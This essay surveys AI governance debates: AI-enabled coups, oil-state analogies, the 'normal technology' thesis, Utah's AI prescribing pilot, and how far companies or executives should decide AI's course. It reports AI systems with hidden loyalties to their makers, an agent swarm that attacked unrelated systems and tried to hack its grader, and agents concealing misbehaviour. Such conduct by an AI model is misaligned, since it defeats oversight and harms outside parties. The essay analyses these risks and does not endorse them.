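- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone inside an AI company or a government could build a system that appears to serve its users but secretly serves its maker. If that system then helped to build later ones, the loyalty could spread to them.
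- **Exclusive access.** A small group could keep for itself AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. For a time, its members would have the equivalent of a huge expert staff that nobody else knew about.

The proposed safeguards are meant to restore the need for other people's consent. AI companies would train models to refuse to help anyone with a coup, including the companies' own executives. Outside auditors would check models for hidden loyalties, and strong internal security would stop insiders from tampering with them. Several institutions would have access to the most powerful capabilities, and companies would disclose what their systems can do and how the companies use them. Governments would require military AI to obey the law and buy it from more than one developer, so that a single corrupted system could not control all their forces.

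Most of these measures need the agreement of the people they are meant to restrain. A president who wants obedient machines may also control the department that buys them. That is a reason to adopt the rules early, while no leader or company can be sure of being the one who benefits from such machines. Having models refuse illegal orders is also an imperfect safeguard. A model can't always distinguish an illegal order from a lawful one in an emergency, and an army will look to replace weapons that often refuse lawful orders.

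### A state too strong or too weak

Sharing powerful AI more widely makes a coup harder, but it may also make a country harder to govern. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) treats a coup and an ungovernable country as opposite ways for a free society to fail. It draws on *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty lasts only where the state and society are strong enough to hold each other in check. AI could tip that balance toward either the state or society.

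If the state gains more, the result is what they call a despotic Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state. AI makes surveillance cheap because it can watch every camera continuously, and a government can then enforce every rule it has. Many existing laws would be unbearable if enforced in full. For example, in 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, which human drivers regularly do at empty junctions, usually without penalty. In Michael Mann's terms, such surveillance adds to a state's infrastructural power, and obedient machines would add to its despotic power by removing the need to negotiate with the people who carry out orders.

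If private groups gain more from AI than the state does, the danger is an absent Leviathan. People could use AI to set up financial arrangements too complicated for tax inspectors to follow, or to invent convincing false identities. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might overwhelm regulators, even if most were doing nothing wrong. Such a state may still need its citizens, but it can't collect their taxes or protect them from one another. Voters lose as well, because the government can't carry out what they decide.

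A remedy for one failure can cause the other. Bullock and colleagues recommend encryption and other techniques that let people share some facts about themselves without revealing the rest. These would limit a strong state but leave a weak one with even less information, so they suggest letting the authorities override the protection in narrowly defined circumstances. The researchers also recommend keeping human officials in charge of automated agencies. But an official who approves thousands of AI decisions a day has little chance to object to any of them, so this would preserve the old check only if officials had the time and authority to refuse.

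### What oil has done to governments

States that depend on oil revenue come closest to testing the leverage argument, because oil brings in a lot of money and employs few people. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states from 1971 to 1997. After allowing for income, religion and other influences, he found that oil exporters were less democratic, including outside the Middle East. Exporters of other minerals were also less democratic, but exporters of farm products were not. Farming takes far more labour, and the income goes to private growers rather than the state.

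Ross tested three explanations for why oil hinders democracy and found at least limited support for each. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less of them. They can also afford bigger security forces. Growth based on oil also doesn't bring the social changes, such as wider education, that tend to lead to democracy. Revenue from AI could pay for favours and policing just as well. A lack of education is less of a concern in the countries now leading in AI, because their people are already educated.

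The link between taxation and democracy is not settled. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist whom Ross quotes, found little evidence that taxation in the region had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they spent the money. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, but not pressure for democracy.

A bigger problem is that oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil, so comparing Saudi Arabia with Sweden can't show what Saudi Arabia would be like without oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, instead followed individual countries over time, with data from 1800 to 2006, to see whether they became less democratic as they earned more from resources. They found no general tendency to do so. They argued that earlier studies may have reversed cause and effect, since a badly governed country may depend on oil because little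 else succeeds there.

Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that two centuries of data can hide a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil. Governments then took over the industry and kept the profit. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to differ before and after this change, they found that oil did make autocracies less likely to become democratic in the later period.

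If they are right, it matters a great deal who receives the money. Profits from AI go first to private companies, and a government gets only what it can tax. A government that depends on a few very large taxpayers has to listen to them, as it once had to listen to millions of workers. So a country like the United States may be more likely to end up with a government that answers to AI companies, and nationalising those companies would make the country more like the oil states.

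Oil can even help democracy. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning showed that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than others in the region, and that dictatorships there were more likely to democratise if they had oil. His explanation, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory well, is that oil money lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich, so the rich have less to fear from elections. AI would have the same effect only if its profits didn't already belong to the rich.

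Some autocrats with oil also treat their people much better than others do. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person, and one man had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. That supports the leverage argument, but it also gives little reason to expect generosity from rulers who have nothing to fear.

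### Countries that were democratic first

Much of the evidence about oil concerns autocracies that stayed autocratic. Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, which summarises a later review of the research, reports that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Making an autocracy last longer is different from turning a democracy into one, which is what people in today's democracies have to fear from AI.

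Norway is the best-known case of a democracy that found oil. When it struck oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials and an active press. By 1995 it ranked sixteenth in the world for reliance on oil and gas, with fuel exports worth 13% of GDP, according to Ross. It put much of the money into a public fund that is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine conclude that institutions have to be strong before the money arrives, and they also want developers to build technology that keeps people economically useful.

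Wealth seems to protect democracies as well. In *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi examined every country they could between 1950 and 1990. No democracy fell with an income above $6,055 per person in 1985 dollars, Argentina's level in 1975. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that income, while 39 of the 69 poorer ones collapsed. Ross criticises them for leaving out oil-rich Middle Eastern states, but the omission probably doesn't affect this result, because those states weren't democracies.

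But 736 years without a collapse doesn't rule out a substantial risk. If each rich democracy had a 0.4% chance of collapsing each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no collapses in that time, and each would have about a one in three chance of collapsing within a century. Since then, V-Dem has reclassified Hungary, which is well above the line, as an electoral autocracy. von Knebel also cites a study by Vanessa Boese and colleagues (2021), which found that economic development makes democratic decline less likely to begin but gives no protection once it has begun. Only about a fifth of the democracies that started to decline avoided a breakdown. This matters for the United States, whose V-Dem scores are already falling.

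AI's effect on democracy also depends on why wealth protects it. Przeworski later suggested that people in rich countries have too much to lose from a fight over power. If so, AI could make democracy safer if it made most people richer. But wealth may also have protected democracy because rich economies depended on millions of skilled workers whom no government could safely antagonise. In that case, AI would remove the protection even as incomes rose. These explanations are hard to separate using historical evidence because, outside the oil states, wealth and skilled workers have nearly always gone together.

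People in democracies have sometimes kept the vote when the state needed them less. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and Germany suspended it in 2011, and neither took the vote away from the young men it no longer needed as conscripts. Retired people seldom work or fight, yet governments court them because they vote in large numbers. These cases suggest that institutions can outlast the bargains that created them. Defenders of the leverage argument can reply that pensioners live among people whom the state still needs, and that a volunteer army is still made up of citizens. Nobody has seen what happens to the vote when the state needs almost no one to work or fight.

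Past cases are therefore a reasonable guide to partial automation. If AI does a third of the work and generates a third of the tax revenue, a country with strong institutions might remain democratic, as Norway has. Past cases are a weaker guide to full automation, because Norway has always needed its workers and even the richest oil monarchies have had to recruit guards. The difference probably matters most in the army and the police, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes still needs its soldiers to be willing to serve, as long as those soldiers are human. Von Knebel also warns that democracy is too young, and the samples too small, for confident generalisations.

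## The case that existing institutions can adapt

Legislatures are most likely to fall behind AI, and rulers are most likely to stop needing their citizens, if AI changes society much faster than earlier technologies did. The best-known argument that it won't is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy as those technologies did, over decades, and think people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

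### Why the change may take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, application and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Application turns the methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of those products through the economy as people and organisations change how they work, and it can be slow even when invention is fast.

Electricity is their main example. It did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained much from it only when they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Each industry had to work this out by experiment.

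AI improves more slowly where mistakes can do serious damage. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took over two decades because the practice put people at risk. Organisations also rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge, which is hard for an AI system to learn.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the ten doublings that AI's time horizon might go through while a law is pending mostly measure invention. Legislators mainly have to deal with how hospitals, banks and schools use AI, which changes more slowly. Citizens would also keep their leverage over governments for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI systems, much as factory work came to consist largely of running machines. But they don't say how many supervisors the economy will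 need or how well the work will pay.

### How old law reaches new technology

A country doesn't need a general AI law to hold someone responsible for what AI does. In 1916, New York's highest court let Donald MacPherson sue Buick after a wheel on his car collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick. The judges extended the ordinary law of negligence to a new kind of product. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

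Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring legislators to foresee every danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think this suits AI better than trying to assess all the risks in advance, but they acknowledge that it is often hard to prove what caused a harm, and that fear of lawsuits can deter useful products.

Regulators who already know an industry can act before anyone is hurt. American aviation authorities hold AI to the same safety standards as other equipment. In 2023, California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. Cruise's owner later stopped funding the robotaxis, and Waymo, which had been more cautious, became the market leader. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped decide which self-driving car companies succeeded, though they compare only four. Clear rules can also help a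 technology spread, as they did for small drones after the Federal Aviation Administration regulated them in 2016.

Social media is a less encouraging example, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit. Investigators can usually find out why a car crashed, but harm from recommendation algorithms is much harder to trace, which is probably one reason regulators have been slow to act. Even for cars, Congress did not require federal safety standards until 1966, fifty years after MacPherson won his case, by which time about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads.

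### An acne prescription in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from a company called Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, for a fee starting at $4.99 a month. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
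3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments that patients apply to their skin.

Utah normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the company needed an exception. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to adjust how an existing rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period. The agency that regulates the industry also has to take part, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports that these agreements can also provide for fines and compensation. The Department of Commerce says that an agreement is not an endorsement of the technology, and that the state wants evidence from real use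 before it makes policy.

Checks on this scale can reveal common errors but will probably miss rare ones. The table assumes that each patient gets one prescription and that the physician spots every serious error. It shows how likely the physician is to find no serious errors even though the AI sometimes makes them.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of none in the first 100 patients | Chance of none in the first 500 patients |
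|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | under 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

The weekly sample could take a while to find the rest. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes an earlier Utah pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% at random. If the acne pilot also used 10%, and the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week with one serious error among them, the physicians would catch an error about once every ten weeks. This is probably good enough for acne creams, because most bad reactions to them are mild and patients can stop using them. It would be much too slow for a drug that could kill someone with one wrong dose.

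The renewal pilot covers a wider range of drugs, and doctors objected to it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, and officials answered the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*. The existing system let the experts object but gave them no veto, and six months later the state approved the acne pilot, in which the AI starts treatments as well as renewing them.

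Utah could move gradually because prescribing without a licence was illegal. The company had to ask permission, and the state could attach conditions. An AI company usually doesn't need a licence to release a new general-purpose model, so officials have far less opportunity to start with 100 users and observe the results.

### Resilience instead of control

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience against the most dangerous uses of AI, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The main alternative is nonproliferation, which would keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on publishing model weights.

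*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) sets out the comparison with nuclear nonproliferation most fully. Nonproliferation has been very expensive, but it works to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hard to hide. AI has no equivalent, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Controls strict enough to last would therefore have to restrict more and more of what people may publish and research. If those controls failed, governments that had relied on them would have few other defences.

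Resilience means placing defences closer to where harm would happen. Hospitals and power companies can use AI to find weaknesses in their own networks before attackers do, and governments can pay outside experts to look for more. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour openly available models and several competing regulators, though they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if anyone built one.

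Getting governments to pay for any of this is difficult. Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam points out that the benefits of a more robust system are spread widely while the costs fall on a few, so everyone tends to invest too little. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, which the American government is bad at. They blame accumulated veto points and excessive procedure. They agree with much of the case against weak governance but would rather repair ordinary policymaking than bypass it.

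### How free societies find their mistakes

Adapting by trial and error works only if someone notices the errors. Political thinkers, especially the philosopher Karl Popper, have long argued that democracy's great advantage is its ability to do this. Journalists can publish bad news, courts can rule against the government, and voters can replace it. Officials in a closed system can hide a failure, sometimes from their own superiors.

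Britain and the Soviet Union each had a nuclear accident in the autumn of 1957, and Britain was more open about it, though it still hid embarrassing information. A tank of waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, and the government did not publicly admit it until 1989. Eleven days later, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England. Within days the authorities banned the sale of milk from nearby farms, and an official inquiry followed. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full report secret, and the public did not see it for thirty years.

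Australia's "Robodebt" scheme is a closer parallel to AI. From 2015, a largely automated system spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly over the year to identify people who had claimed too much. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits, and could receive a demand for repayment. The government pursued about 430,000 people. Journalists reported their stories, and in 2019 a court case established that such debts were unlawful. The opposition promised a public inquiry and held it after winning the 2022 election. All the institutions in Popper's argument did their part, but the court case ended four years after the scheme began, and the inquiry's report came after eight.

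Free societies can also undo excessive control. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions, and that encryption later made online banking possible.

Self-correction depends on outsiders being able to see what went wrong. With Robodebt they could, because the victims had letters demanding money. It is harder when the evidence is inside an AI company, as with the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. This argument also relies on the checks that V-Dem found weakening fastest in the United States, particularly legislative oversight. AI may weaken them further. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) argues that handing skilled work to machines erodes the expertise that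 institutions accumulate. The physicians who check Utah's prescriptions, for example, learned to recognise errors by treating patients themselves.

### The predictions in 2026

The economic prediction has held up well so far. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) examined whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, he agreed with them about jobs. Economic growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some occupations that had seemed easy to automate. Thompson disagreed with them about the risks.

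AI's popularity is harder to reconcile with slow diffusion. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, more than a billion people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that such counts mean little unless we know how many hours people spend using AI and what they use it for, which is fair for casual use. They also wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan acknowledged that their own field was the first to face the question of how to adapt.

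Mathematics is another awkward case for the 2025 essay, which predicted that AI would far surpass people at relatively few real-world mental tasks, as it had at chess. AI has since solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. The gap explains why AI succeeded early in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and may also explain why acne treatment still needs a physician's review. But the gap may not last, and the three researchers expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly.

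Narayanan and Kapoor were most clearly wrong about hacking. In 2025, they thought that automated tools for finding software flaws tended to favour defenders. The best models can now break into well-protected networks in tests. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now consider it plausible that AI will give attackers the advantage. They call for urgent action and want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their AI agents do.

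Proponents argue that events also matched the prediction that warning signs would appear before serious harm. AI agents misbehaved publicly while they were still bad at hiding it, and the reaction was fierce. This is encouraging, but an agent that hid its misbehavior well might have gone unnoticed, so the known cases can't show that all the warning signs have been visible.

Two other predictions from 2025 will be difficult to settle. One was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, but elections are too infrequent to provide much evidence. The other was that AI would be no better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. No ethics committee would approve an experiment that persuaded people to seriously harm themselves.

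### When there is time to learn

This approach depends on damage arriving slowly enough, and being reversible enough, for people to learn from it. Acne creams meet this condition easily. Cars met it despite a terrible death toll, because each crash killed only a few people and the country could still write better rules afterward. Robodebt met it in part, since the government could refund the money but couldn't undo the years of distress.

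Institutions may not have time to adapt to the misuse of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work, so slow diffusion gives no protection against a cyberattack or an engineered disease. They propose building defences beforehand, which means acting before the evidence is complete. That narrows their disagreement with people who want precautionary controls, because both groups are asking governments to spend money or restrict something based on a forecast.

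A sudden jump in what AI can do would also violate the condition. Narayanan says the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, makes future effects very different from past ones. He takes the possibility seriously but isn't very worried, because he doesn't think any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

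Concentrated power is the hardest case for existing institutions, because whoever holds it can stop them from correcting mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor count it among AI's serious risks and want to prevent it by spreading the technology widely. But their 2025 essay leaves out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. It therefore doesn't address the worry that a leader could replace soldiers, who might refuse an order, with machines that would obey it, after which voters and judges could reverse the decision only if the leader let them.

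## The case for leaving the decisions to companies or national executives

Some people who doubt that legislatures can keep up with AI would give them a smaller role. One group would leave most decisions to the companies that build AI and the customers who buy it. Another wants heads of government to direct AI, because it thinks AI matters too much to national security to leave to legislatures or markets.

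### What companies know that legislators don't

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument that markets use knowledge better than officials do. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on, he wrote, is scattered among people such as a shipper who knows which steamers will sail half empty. No planning office could collect it all before it went out of date, but prices let people act on it anyway. If a tin mine fails, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why.

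This argument seems to fit AI. A hospital or a law firm finds out where a model is useful by trying it, and no committee could list those uses in advance. Legislators also know much less about the models than the companies that build them. Oliphant (2026) writes in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* that new models have appeared so quickly that the average member of Congress probably had little idea what was going on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours regulation but shares the worry that legislators can't keep up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

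In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that governments might ban poisons or require precautions in using them, and he noted that the harm from a factory's smoke extends beyond its owner's property. The worst risks from frontier models are more like that smoke than like a shortage of tin, which markets can manage through prices. Hayek was also writing about knowledge spread among millions of people, whereas a handful of companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier models. Letting their executives decide for everyone would be a little like the central planning he criticised.

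Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the best-known case for relying on markets in 2026. He told a San Francisco conference on September 15, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He argued that market forces can manage AI's risks (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*).

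Two days later, in Scotland, Huang was less absolute. He said that AI is a technology, so governments should regulate the products people make with it, and that industries such as healthcare and transport already have rules. He accepted that governments should add laws where a use of AI goes wrong and existing laws are inadequate. Stanciuc's *Regulate the products* (2026) also reports Huang's view that safety is "good old-fashioned engineering" and that companies should test AI in sealed laboratories, as they would an aircraft engine, and release it only when it is ready. Nvidia gains from fast growth because it sells the chips that many AI companies depend on, though this doesn't make Huang wrong.

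His argument works best for faults that customers notice and can punish, and less well for harm that happens before anything goes on sale. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. A properly sealed laboratory would have prevented this, but market pressure did not force OpenAI to build one. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If the report is right, people at the company had the knowledge that legislators lacked, and their managers didn't act on it.

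### The American administration's reasons

The Trump administration mostly agrees with Huang. *AI Regulation in Development?*, a review by the law firm Haug Partners, reports that the White House attributes much of the American industry's success to its own refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". In June 2026, the president invited companies to show the government their strongest models before release. His science office said he had not ordered them to because overseeing every new model would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The lawyers add that he may also lack the power to compel companies without new legislation.

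Trump has called talk of AI risk a hoax. His adviser David Sacks and House Speaker Mike Johnson say that safety is mainly the companies' job, according to *AI安全之争愈演愈烈，黄仁勋：无需任何新法律* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Sacks told CBS News that public fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). When the leading companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September, Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing".

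Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks thinks product liability should discipline companies, and that he opposes having officials approve models. Liability fits Hayek's argument well because nobody has to predict a harm in advance. Europe's strict new liability rules take effect on December 9, 2026, and should eventually provide some evidence about how well liability works for AI.

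Some harms may be too large for liability to deter. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic might survive a $300 billion bill, since it was valued at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. A developer worth $20 billion would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so a potential $300 billion bill would deter it no more than a $20 billion one. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, an otherwise critical review.

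### Rules that protect the companies already ahead

Regulation could also make things worse. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and that it mostly serves them. A rule that adds a few dollars to everyone's bills may greatly enrich a few firms, while no customer loses enough to fight it. Stigler thought industries want subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitutes and fixed prices. One of his examples was the board that regulated airlines, which let no major new airline into the market for decades.

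Stigler also tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks, which were taking freight from American railways in the early 1930s. He found that limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. Road quality mattered too, but organised interests helped to explain the limits.

AI companies could benefit in the same way. Suppose a safety law costs each developer $10 million a year. A company that has just raised $81 billion, as Anthropic did in November, could easily pay that, but a start-up with $5 million in the bank would go out of business. Amodei has also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He acknowledges that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, and competition law generally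 forbids rivals to agree to slow their progress.

Critics across the political spectrum object to this. On the right, the Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes a demand that companies stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended so they can "form a cartel". On the left, in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Ingham reports that Cohere, a smaller AI company, objects to the leading laboratories setting joint standards.

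A law's terms determine whether it would protect the leading companies. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require plans for catastrophic risks only from frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, so it would spare start-ups. Amodei says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, which someone seeking protection would be unlikely to request.

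Anthropic's draft bill sets a high bar for government action. It would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quotes these terms from Politico and calls the bill a bad joke. Californian law already sets a similar bar.

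Stigler's theory also counts against people who cite it to oppose all regulation, because an industry with enough influence to write its own rules could use that influence to avoid having any, if that suited it better. Capture is a good reason to ask who drafted a law and whom it exempts, but it doesn't show how much regulation there should be.

### The race with China

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known argument for executive direction. He thought it strikingly plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Hundreds of millions of automated researchers might then fit a decade of progress into a year, and the leading country would gain a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner thought start-ups could not keep their secrets from Chinese spies, and he expected the American government to take charge by 2027 or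 2028 with a project like the Manhattan Project. He also considered government control safer because a government, unlike a start-up, has courts, a constitution and a chain of command.

His forecast about research has held up better than the one about government. AI does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, but as of December 2026 those companies still build the strongest American models. A commission that advises Congress on China did recommend a "Manhattan Project-like" programme in November 2024.

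In 2026, prominent proponents of the argument mostly cite China as a reason not to stop, and they call for less state action than Aschenbrenner did. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants democratic countries to coordinate among themselves and then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and he backs three bills that he hopes will slow China down. Trump, who according to Basu treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, has promised not to "stifle" the technology.

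The American lead is probably short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei runs one of the competing companies, and outsiders can't easily check his figure because companies can keep their strongest models private.

A lead of that size makes it risky for the United States to slow down alone for years, but it does not show that a president could run AI development better than the competing companies that built the lead. A central project might guard secrets better, but it would give up much of the competition and decentralized experimentation that Hayek valued. If someone proposes a national project, people who cite both Hayek and China against new laws have to choose between the two arguments.

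The short American lead can also be an argument for a treaty. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who think it will take many years of slower development to make the risks very small. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, they would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. They would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing. An American president would lead such talks, but the Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty.

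### What companies have done voluntarily

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and secure its weights. He said no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects such as alignment.

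Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. But Amodei's stated aim was to make the next model safer, and the estimate doesn't measure whether the extra weeks and staff will achieve that.

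Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. The forecasters expect these waits to have a larger effect:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
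| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The top row assumes that the 14-day wait stays in place while AI is speeding up its own development. The bottom row assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. A law that imposed the longer wait on American companies alone could use up a substantial part of a lead that, by Amodei's estimate, is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's delay of a few days barely reduces that lead, so competition with China is a poor objection to it, though a better one to what Amodei wants Congress to require.

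The voluntary steps look tiny to people who want AI development to stop. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing down to 85 km/h.

OpenAI has held back in a different way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reports. That may spare it some pressure from public shareholders, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, and they will want a return too.

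### Who can hold a company to its word

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Constantin (2026) sets out the centre's charges in *'Not a safe AI company'*. In November the centre organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first" and uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. More than 1,000 people signed, including some who want AI built as fast as possible and others who campaign for a pause. Agreement between such opposed groups is striking, but it can't show that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals.

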